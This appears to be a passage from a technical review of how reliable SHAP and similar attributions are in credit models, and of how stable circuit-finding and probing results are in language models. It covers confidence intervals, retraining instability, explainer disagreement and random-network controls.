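Goldwasser and Hooker turn this idea into a test for any number of features. They compare the leader with every other feature and calculate how surprising each lead would be if the leader did not truly rank higher, given that it came first in the sample. The leader passes only if every comparison is significant. When the comparison with the runner-up is the least convincing, the test reduces to the calculation above. To verify an order, the analyst then tests second place against every feature below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. To verify only which features make up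 the top five, the analyst compares each of the five with each feature outside.

An older approach corrects for the number of pairs compared, which is 190 for 20 features. Goldwasser and Hooker's test avoids that correction and tended to verify more ranks. It assumes that the attributions are independent, unbiased and roughly normal, with known variances. KernelSHAP's attributions are not quite independent, because they come from the same groups. Goldwasser and Hooker tested it on them anyway, using 30 inputs from each of five datasets and explaining each input 50 times. The test was if anything cautious, and its error rate never exceeded the chosen level.

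The rankings were often too uncertain to use. For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German credit data, the test could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level, and the median number of verified ranks was one. These failures depend on the number of draws as well as the model, and more draws would settle many of the close cases. But a lender that used similar runs to list four main reasons for each refusal would often have no statistical support for their order.

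The same arithmetic gives a sample size. If the difference of 0.02 held, the number of draws needed for each feature would be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.2^2 + 0.2^2) \approx 769$$

Even if the true difference were exactly 0.02, a new run with 769 draws per feature would exceed the threshold only about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin, for example 10%, which would raise the chance to about 54%. For an 80% chance, the analyst needs about 1,570 draws.

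Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the attributions differ. With 769 draws, the interval for open accounts would run from 0.086 to 0.114 and the one for debt from 0.066 to 0.094. These intervals overlap, but the difference just reaches statistical significance because errors in the two attributions partly offset each other.

These tests account only for the variation that the standard errors capture. If the explainer used one fixed set of references, the tests verify the order only for that set.

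### Stopping when a result looks significant

If an analyst gets *z* = 1.41 and keeps adding draws and checking again until the result passes, the error rate rises, as Goldwasser and Hooker point out. Each check is another opportunity for a large difference to arise by chance, and the analyst stops at the first one. If two features are equally important and the analyst checks ten times, after equal batches of draws, the chance that at least one check passes at the 5% level is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false result is eventually certain.

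A sequential test limits the false claims that repeated checking can cause. After each batch, the analyst calculates how many times more likely the data are if one feature truly leads another than if there is no lead. The analyst accepts the order only when that ratio exceeds (1 − β)/α, where α is the permitted rate of false claims and β is the permitted rate of missed ones. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the ratio must exceed 16. The test is demanding because its threshold allows for any number of checks. At the 10% level, Goldwasser and Hooker's version did not verify a full order for the top five features on any of their five datasets.

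Their other method discards the data for a pair that fails and draws a new sample, using the formula above to choose its size. It suits Shapley sampling, which draws separately for each feature, but not KernelSHAP, which uses one set of groups for all the features. The method concentrates sampling on close pairs and was generally faster than the sequential test. In the experiments, error rates stayed within the chosen limits, although some reached the limit exactly. Fresh data makes each test independent of the last, but errors still accumulate over repeated attempts. Three fresh tests of two tied features, each at 5%, have a 14% chance of at least one false result. An auditor who uses this method should limit the number of attempts in advance or divide the error rate among them.

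Kariyappa and colleagues use a looser rule for credit refusals. Their explainer concentrates its sampling on features near the boundary of the top group and stops when the intervals of features inside the group overlap those outside by no more than a tolerance. On average, it needed about a fifth as many samples as methods that narrow every interval. The guarantee is weaker, as Goldwasser and Hooker object, because a feature that belongs just outside the top group can replace one inside. In the example, a tolerance of 0.03 would allow either open accounts or debt as the top feature. The rule also uses the same confidence level at every check, so its stated error rate does not account for repeated checking.

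A rule that stops sampling based only on precision, as Covert and Lee's does, is much less of a problem because it does not favour any particular ranking. An auditor who receives only the final interval cannot tell which kind of rule the provider used.

### Averages over a finite set of cases

A validator approving a whole model usually wants to know how much a feature matters across many applicants. Positive and negative attributions would cancel in a plain average, so the usual measures are the mean absolute SHAP value and the mean squared SHAP value. If the model and reference data are fixed and each attribution is exact, the interval is the average over a random sample of applicants, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

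Taking absolute values or squares of noisy attributions biases their average upward, because random errors no longer cancel. Suppose a feature's true attribution is zero for every applicant, because its effects in different groups cancel, and the explainer's estimates have a standard error of 0.05. The average absolute estimate is then about 0.04. With 10,000 applicants, the 95% interval runs from 0.039 to 0.041 and excludes the true value of zero. Adding applicants narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias.

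*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) removes this bias for a related measure, based on how well some of a model's features predict its output. The calculation squares the gap between the actual output and the average output given those features, and the explainer can only estimate that average from random draws. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, calculates the gap from each half, and multiplies the two results. The random errors in the halves are independent, so their product averages zero, whereas the square of a single error is always positive.

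In 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With only 100 datasets, these rates are consistent with true coverage of exactly 95%. The simulation used a linear model and independent features, which are favourable conditions for the method. In other settings, the method has to estimate how the features depend on one another, and if it assumes the wrong form of dependence, the interval centres on the wrong value. Gnasso proves a limit on the size of that error.

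The interval can describe a deployed model, because the method allows the model to be a fixed function. The method applies to the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from matching cases. Another version fills them in from the whole population, and Gnasso regards the two as answers to different questions. Gnasso also notes that existing software for the first version, including shapr, provides no intervals with established coverage.

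### Correcting for errors in a fitted model

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, deal with a different estimand. Let μ₀(*x*) be the true average outcome for people with features *x*, such as the actual default rate among applicants with a certain income and debt. They define the SHAP value φ*ₐ*(*x*) of feature *a* from this unknown function instead of from any fitted model. The quantity to be measured is

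$$\theta_p = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi_a(X)|^p$$

With *p* = 1 this is the mean absolute SHAP value, and with *p* = 2 the mean squared value.

The obvious approach, averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values of a fitted model, carries the model's errors into the estimate. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true mean squared SHAP value is 1. Many training methods deliberately shrink their estimates towards zero, so the fitted model might have a slope of 0.9. Its mean squared SHAP value would then be 0.9² = 0.81, and averaging over more cases would not bring that closer to 1.

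Training on more data reduces the model's error, but more slowly than it narrows the interval. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, while the error of a flexible model might shrink in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/4). With 10,000 cases, those factors are 0.01 and 0.1. With a million, they are 0.001 and about 0.03, so the bias grows relative to the interval's width, and the interval misses the true value more often.

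Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms. For two independent cases, with features *X* and *X′* and an outcome *Y′* for the latter, they calculate

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\} + \hat\alpha(X')\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\}$$

The hats mark quantities estimated from data, and ψ is the attribution for *X* with *X′* as its only reference. The middle term corrects errors in the estimated SHAP values. The last term uses the model's prediction errors to correct the model, with weights α̂ that reflect how much an error at each point affects the answer. Whitehouse and colleagues average the result over all pairs of cases, using each case both as *X* and as *X′*.

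In the single-feature example, the last term adds the average of 2 × 0.9*X* × (*Y* − 0.9*X*), which is 0.18, and raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.99. The remaining error is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error in the slope. After the correction, only squares and products of the estimation errors remain, and these can become negligible beside the standard error. The ordinary formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√*n*, then has the right coverage in large samples. For this to hold, the analyst must fit the model and the weights on separate data from the cases in the average, and the errors in both must shrink fast enough.

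The mean absolute SHAP value, the measure analysts use most, needs an extra step because the correction relies on derivatives. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, where many features' SHAP values lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that follows it more closely as the sample grows. When a feature has no effect at all, the estimated variance also goes to zero and the usual theory fails. Setting a minimum for the variance gives a valid interval, though wider than necessary.

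The guarantees apply to large samples. The paper's experiments measure how accurately the method learns SHAP values and show that correction terms reduce the error. They don't measure how often the interval contains the true value, so its coverage with a few thousand loan files has not yet been shown.

The larger issue for an auditor is that the interval estimates a property of the process that generated the data, here the relation between borrowers' features and their defaults, rather than a property of the deployed model. In the example, the deployed model has a slope of 0.9, so 0.81 is exactly right for that model. The correction makes the estimate less accurate for the model, even though it describes borrowers better.

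This difference could hide what an audit is looking for. Suppose postcode has no bearing on default among people with the same income and debt, but the lender's model penalises some postcodes anyway. The true importance of postcode is zero, and Whitehouse and colleagues' interval would converge to zero however heavily the model used it. To audit the model, the analyst should keep it fixed and average its own attributions over a random sample of applicants, with enough draws for each applicant to keep the noise small. The corrected interval is instead useful for checking whether a feature the model relies on has any real connection with the outcome.

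### The training of the model

The methods differ in which errors they include:

| Interval | Explainer's sampling | Sample of references | Finite set of cases | Training of the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert and Lee, one case | Yes | No | Does not apply | No |
| Slack and colleagues | Yes | No | Does not apply | No |
| Merrick and Taly, exact Shapley values | None to cover | Yes | Does not apply | No |
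| Merrick and Taly, sampled orders | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| Gnasso | Yes | Yes, if the estimated dependence is right | Yes | No |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | None to cover | Yes | Yes | Different estimand |

The last column matters little when the auditor is asking about one model that will stay in use unchanged, because variation between training runs is not an error in that model's explanation. The column matters if the lender retrains every month and the auditor wants to approve the procedure, or if someone reads the attributions as facts about borrowers.

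Retraining on resampled data directly measures this variation. Each new model gets its own attributions, and the spread between models shows how much an explanation depends on chance differences in training. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses this retraining to check another approach, which gives each attribution a range under an assumed level of uncertainty and identifies which features stay important throughout that range. The range is not a confidence interval, because its width depends on the uncertainty the analyst assumes and it has no stated coverage rate.

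## How attributions change with retraining, method and data coding

A confidence interval for an attribution assumes a fixed model, explainer and data coding. An analyst can test how much each of these matters by changing it, holding the other two fixed and rerunning the analysis. In such studies, some rankings hardly change, while others reverse almost half the time.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

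Training usually involves random choices, such as which rows of data the software uses at each step. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so a lender that retrains with a new seed gets a slightly different model. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. If income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one model in the set may rely mainly on income and another mainly on the ratio.

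In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP, which concerns how attributions add up.)

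No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the set rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose income has the larger attribution in model A and the debt ratio has the larger one in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them above the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income higher for model B too, so it isn't faithful to model B.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. Its practical importance depends on how often ordinary training produces models that disagree.

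Gradient boosting, a popular way to train models on tabular data, can easily give two correlated features unequal attributions. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so later trees have less to learn from the debt ratio. With another seed, the debt ratio might come first. In an idealised calculation, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or about five times at a correlation of 0.9. The imbalance was smaller in an experiment with one-split trees, which used the first feature about twice as often as the other.

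Neural networks varied even more. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 of them on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, and 380 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of the networks. The explainer's sampling could account for only a little of this. When they reran KernelSHAP on one network with different reference data, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 reference cases and 4% with 200.

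### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair departed from its usual order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. By this test, 52 datasets (68%; 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

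A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and that pair may be unimportant, so the result does not mean that 68% of rankings are useless. In the German credit data, the unstable pair that the study followed up was the applicant's job and whether they had a telephone, neither of which was among the four highest-ranked features.

The study treats 68% as a lower bound, because testing 20 models would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true rate of 5% would fail the test 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with ten such pairs would have about a 54% chance of failing if the pairs varied independently. Datasets with more features have many more pairs, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%.

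The credit examples are also mixed. The study opens with an illustrative example in which a lender retrains its model 20 times, and income ranks first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. In the study's simulation, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, and their order flipped 8% of the time. Income and credit score never switched order, despite a correlation of 0.98.

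Explanations of single decisions were less stable. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of pay, 25 models scored the applicants. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model scored them. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. Some applicants might not care which of these a refusal letter named, but others might if they could change only one of them.

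In real data from Lending Club on 32,581 loans, no pairs of features were unstable. Three pairs of features were correlated, but in each pair one feature clearly mattered more. For example, the borrower's age was about three times as important as the length of the credit history, although the correlation between them was 0.86.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models with different seeds, compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and average the results. To decide whether one feature really ranks above another, the analyst calculates

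$$Z = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two averages, *M* is the number of models, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. If *Z* is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie, so a stable ranking may be incomplete. The lender would report that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors, without saying which came first.

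A tie may also mean only that the analyst trained too few models. For a 5% chance of getting the order of the averages wrong, the number of models required is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true gap. If the gap is 0.35 of its standard deviation, 23 models are enough. If it is 0.15, the number rises to about 120. The least stable pair in the breast-cancer data, two measures of size called "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a gap of about that size. Their order flipped 45% of the time with one model and still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average to look at.

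A significant *Z* can establish the average order, but the lender's next model may still reverse it. Suppose the gap is half its standard deviation and the analyst trains 25 models. *Z* is then about 2.5, which passes the test. Another average of 25 models would reverse the order less than 1% of the time, but a single retrained model would reverse it about 31% of the time.

### Whether the average describes the deployed model

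If a lender's deployed model relies heavily on postcode, while 24 retrained versions rely mostly on income, averaging the attributions across models would make postcode look minor. The average would be a fair summary of the lender's training procedure, but a poor account of why the deployed model refused anyone. The difference would matter most to people whose income and postcode favour different decisions, such as a high earner in a poor postcode.

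The problem is even clearer with the lasso, a way of training linear models that use few features. Given two highly correlated features, it tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can vary between training runs. Averaging the attributions over those runs would assign importance to both features, including the one the deployed model does not use.

Caraker and colleagues accept that averaging explains what a type of model tends to learn, and suggest that anyone debugging a deployed model should report that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability. They also argue that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination, where a model uses a feature such as postcode in place of race, can be no better than a coin toss. This is true when two auditors examine separately trained copies of a model and the features they compare are equally important on average. If they examine the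 same deployed model, with the same method and enough sampling, they should get the same ranking.

If the lender replaces its model regularly, retraining shows the auditor how long a finding is likely to last. The auditor needs the training data and software to retrain the model, or must trust the provider's reruns. A provider that trains many models can also choose the one with the most convenient explanation, which is a form of fairwashing.

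### Changing the explainer

An auditor can get a different ranking from the same deployed model by using another explainer. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explainers on eight models and four datasets (two tabular, one of news text and one of images): LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. They ran the explainers that rely on sampling until the results settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

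They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement in other ways:

- the share of top features that two explanations have in common
- the share that are also in the same position
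- the share that have the same sign
- the share that match in both position and sign
- the correlation between the two rankings
- the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order

If one explanation lists income, debt and open accounts, and another lists debt, income and open accounts, they agree completely by a measure that ignores order, but on only one feature in three by a measure that compares positions.

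For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Their lists of the top five features overlapped more, but that is weak evidence of agreement because the data have only seven features, and two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average. The explainers disagreed more on the German credit data, which have 20 features. On the news text, most pairs of explainers put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

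Some of the disagreement arises even when each method is correct, because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Suppose a score is three times feature A plus feature B, the baseline is zero, and an applicant has A = 1 and B = 10. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of each feature. It is 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the score relative to the baseline. It gives 3 to A and 10 to B, so B ranks first.

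The highest agreement was between LIME and KernelSHAP on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The two methods are closely related and used the same patches of each image, so their agreement does not independently confirm that either is right. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Practitioners had no reliable way to choose when explanations conflicted. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

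Another approach is to train the model so that explainers agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a training method that lets the developer control how much the explanations differ. This could reduce confusion for users, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence. An auditor who finds that two explainers agree would need to know whether the provider trained the model to make them agree.

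### Changing how the data are coded

A dataset can record age in years or in bands such as "under 30". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect of this choice on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. For each set of age bands, they trained a new model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. For some people, age moved by as much as 20 places in the SHAP ranking of features. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

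Part of this change may be real, because a model given only broad age bands has less information about age and may use it less. The number of places also depends on how the ranking treats categories. The data had only eight features, so a move of 20 places was possible only because each category, such as each type of job, was ranked separately.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the model fixed and varied how age was coded. He trained a random forest on older census data, again to predict income, and then replaced each person's age in the model's input with the midpoint of an age band. The bands were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people. He explained the same 120 predictions under each coding with KernelSHAP and LIME, and also reran both explainers on the original data to measure how much their results varied when the data stayed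 the same.

The table shows the typical change in the attribution for age, as a share of the total size of all attributions, and the share of people whose predicted class changed.

| Coding of age | SHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bands, equal width | 5.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 5 bands, equal width | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 bands, equal width | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 3 bands, equal numbers | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
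| 5 bands, equal numbers | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 bands, equal numbers | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| No change, explainer rerun | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0% |

SHAP attributions changed by more than their rerun noise under every data coding. LIME attributions clearly exceeded their noise only with three equally wide bands, though on LIME's original scale they also slightly exceeded it with three bands of equal numbers. The top three features for the typical person stayed the same throughout.

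LIME's smaller response does not make it more reliable than SHAP, because its results varied about five times as much from run to run, which makes real changes harder to detect. Using more altered copies of each input should reduce this noise, and some changes that it had hidden would then exceed it. SHAP values also have to add up to the model's output, so they must reflect any change in that output, but the constant term in LIME's fitted model can account for some of the change.

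SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault either, because the attribution changed at least partly due to a different model input. With three equally wide age bands, the model treated everyone under 41 as if they were 29. Patel proved that using KernelSHAP to explain the model with banded ages is exactly the same as using it to explain the original model with the ages of both the person and the reference cases rounded.

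Checking accuracy would not have revealed the change, because the model's performance on new data stayed almost the same. Yet under every coding, at least 45% of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in SHAP's attribution for age that was unusually large compared with the variation between reruns.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Patel reports medians, which can hide large changes for a few people, while the 20-place change in Hwang and colleagues' study was an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues also give an example in which age fell from first to fifth for one person even though the model stayed fixed. Patel's study covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so it cannot establish that the top of a ranking is generally safe from such changes.

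### What separates stable rankings from unstable ones

High correlation does not by itself make a ranking unstable. In the breast-cancer data, one pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, while worst perimeter and worst area, with a correlation of 0.98, flipped 48% of the time. The more important factor is the gap between two attributions compared with how much that gap varies between repetitions. Caraker and colleagues measured this for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets:

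| Gap divided by its standard deviation | Pairs | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0% |

A bell-curve calculation matches most of these rates but predicts about 40% for the first row, so it is unreliable for the closest pairs. It is also hard to predict how different two features' real effects must be to avoid flips. Two of the study's simulations had the same correlation (0.9) and the same difference in effect, but one had a flip rate of 48% and the other had no flips.

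The size of the gaps between attributions probably also explains why the top three features in Patel's study rarely changed. A 5% shift can reorder features in the middle of a list, where attributions are close together, without closing a larger gap at the top. A longer list has more features with similar attributions, so an auditor can expect more of its order to be unreliable.

This reasoning works for retraining and for rerunning an explainer, because both produce variation that an analyst can measure and average out. It does not settle a disagreement between a gradient and a SHAP value, which can remain however often the analyst repeats both. The auditor has to decide which quantity answers the question, preferably before seeing the results. Choosing how to code the data is usually easier, because an auditor explaining a decision should use the data in the form the deployed model received.

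## Repeat runs and random-network controls for language-model internals

Claims about a language model's internals also depend on choices that another analyst might make differently. An analyst looking for a circuit chooses which test sentences to use, how to disturb the network and how many parts to keep. Repeating the search with other choices shows how much the result depends on them. Running it on a network that lacks the mechanism shows whether the method would have produced a convincing result anyway.

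### How researchers find a circuit

In a common test task, a sentence gives the year a war began, such as 1973, and the model has to complete the year it ended, which starts with "19". Any two digits above 73 make sense. To find out which parts of the network handle this, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are its processing units, and each edge carries one unit's output to a later unit. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 32,491 edges. The search has four steps:

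1. Run the model on the sentence and measure its answer, for example as the probability of the sensible years minus the probability of the others.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, such as one in which the war began in 1901, and save the activations, the numbers that pass along the edges.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the activation on one edge with the saved one, and measure how much the answer changes.
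4. Do this for every edge and many sentences, average the changes for each edge, and keep the edges with the largest averages.

The score of edge *e* for a sentence *x* and its corrupted version *x′* is

$$S(e,x,x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

*Y* is the measured answer and *Mₑ* is the activation on the edge. If *Y* falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after the swap, the score is −0.15.

Computing exact scores takes two model runs per edge per sentence, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 sentences in GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the activations on the original and corrupted inputs by a gradient. A refined version averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, much as integrated gradients does.

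### How much circuits change between runs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how stable such circuits are in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were completing the year, identifying who receives something in a short story about two people, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun.

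They calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on the first two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across sentences was often close to half its mean. For the approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An edge can vary a lot from sentence to sentence and still have a precise average. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 sentences gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But when an analyst keeps only the edges above a cutoff, the selection can still change between repetitions. Suppose an edge has a true average of 10 with a standard error of 1, and the cutoff is 9.5. The edge will be left out of the circuit in about 31% of repetitions, and a network with thousands of edges can have many this close to the cutoff.

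To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset at random from the original sentences, so that some sentences appeared more than once and others not at all, and then repeated the search. They did this 100 times and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of edges in both circuits}}{\text{number of edges in at least one of them}}$$

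The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Two circuits of 25 edges that share 18 have 32 distinct edges between them, so their index is 18/32, or 0.56, about the average Méloux and colleagues found with the bootstrap. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean without the verb task |
|---|---|---|
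| Bootstrap sample of the same sentences | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column gives a fairer comparison, because the study did not paraphrase the verb task.

New datasets changed the circuits less than the bootstrap did, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate a fresh draw of data. The bootstrap circuits were also much less accurate. On the two-person stories, circuits from the basic Llama model disagreed with the full model 66% of the time under the bootstrap and 15% of the time with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of sentences, so 0.561 may overstate the effect of sampling alone.

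The analyst's settings could matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined the scores and what they swapped in for the original activations. Two of the resulting circuits for completing the year shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, an index of 0.086. This is partly because one circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, which capped the index at 0.36. But the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of sentences, so an auditor could not have used accuracy to choose between them.

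The search was still far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and a few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Two random sets of 25 edges would share any edge only about 2% of the time. The circuits varied from run to run but came from the same small part of the network.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 25 edges each would have to share at least 23 edges to have an index above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passed, and it produced the same circuit every time.

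The bar is a reasonable minimum for reporting, but the evidence behind it comes from small models, simple language tasks and one family of search methods. The larger models were less stable, but frontier models are far larger, and two sizes are too few to extrapolate from. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the most important edges stay the same across runs and only minor ones change. Meeting the bar would show only that the search gives repeatable results under one set of choices.

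### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Instead of repeating the search, an auditor can take a published circuit and test whether it does what its discoverers say. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the full model. It fails if it outscores the full model on significantly fewer than 40% or more than 60% of inputs.
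- Independence: once the analyst disables the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the analyst has added for comparison.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into small networks and four discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
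|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing software documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two-person stories | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing the year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, the largest network in the study. Each still matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges from the year circuit, and about a fifth from the one for two-person stories, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

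Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant discrepancy, and a test on few inputs is unlikely to find one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a poor circuit would pass. An auditor should therefore ask for a confidence interval for the difference between the circuit and the model. The interval would be wide if the provider used too few inputs.

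Researchers also commonly argue for a circuit by showing that disabling it breaks the behaviour. Shi and colleagues found that the result of this test can depend on the method of disabling. When they used activations from corrupted sentences to disable parts of GPT-2 small, disabling the whole model did less damage on two tasks than disabling the circuit alone. This effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

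### Random networks as controls

A computational null is a network that lacks the mechanism in question. The analyst examines it in the same way as the real network. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers in 2009 scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in the brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis involved testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

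*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from Google. The paper gives the network random weights, runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and tests whether its internal activity correlates with the reviewer's opinion. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network is untrained.

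Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably rule out those weak correlations. If an analyst tests 1,000 correlations at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each correlation would have to pass at the 0.005% level.

The correction cannot remove a real pattern that has nothing to do with training. A random network still consistently turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on those activations can learn to tell "terrible" from "wonderful". The probe's success is not due to chance, so it will pass a test against chance.

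The better comparison is with other random networks. The analyst applies the same method to *B* of them and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, the trained network must beat at least 96 of them for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

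*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the opinion in a film review much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

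The third test looked for geographical knowledge in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the test randomized the main layers but kept the trained embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each word before any processing. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, and probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers. So the model builds up some geographical information, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

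Suppose a provider has a probe that detects deception with 90% accuracy, and the same probe reaches 88% on random networks. The probe may still be useful as an alarm, since an alarm only needs to be accurate. But most of its accuracy would come from the wording of the test cases, so the provider could not cite that accuracy as evidence that the model has an internal representation of deceiving someone.

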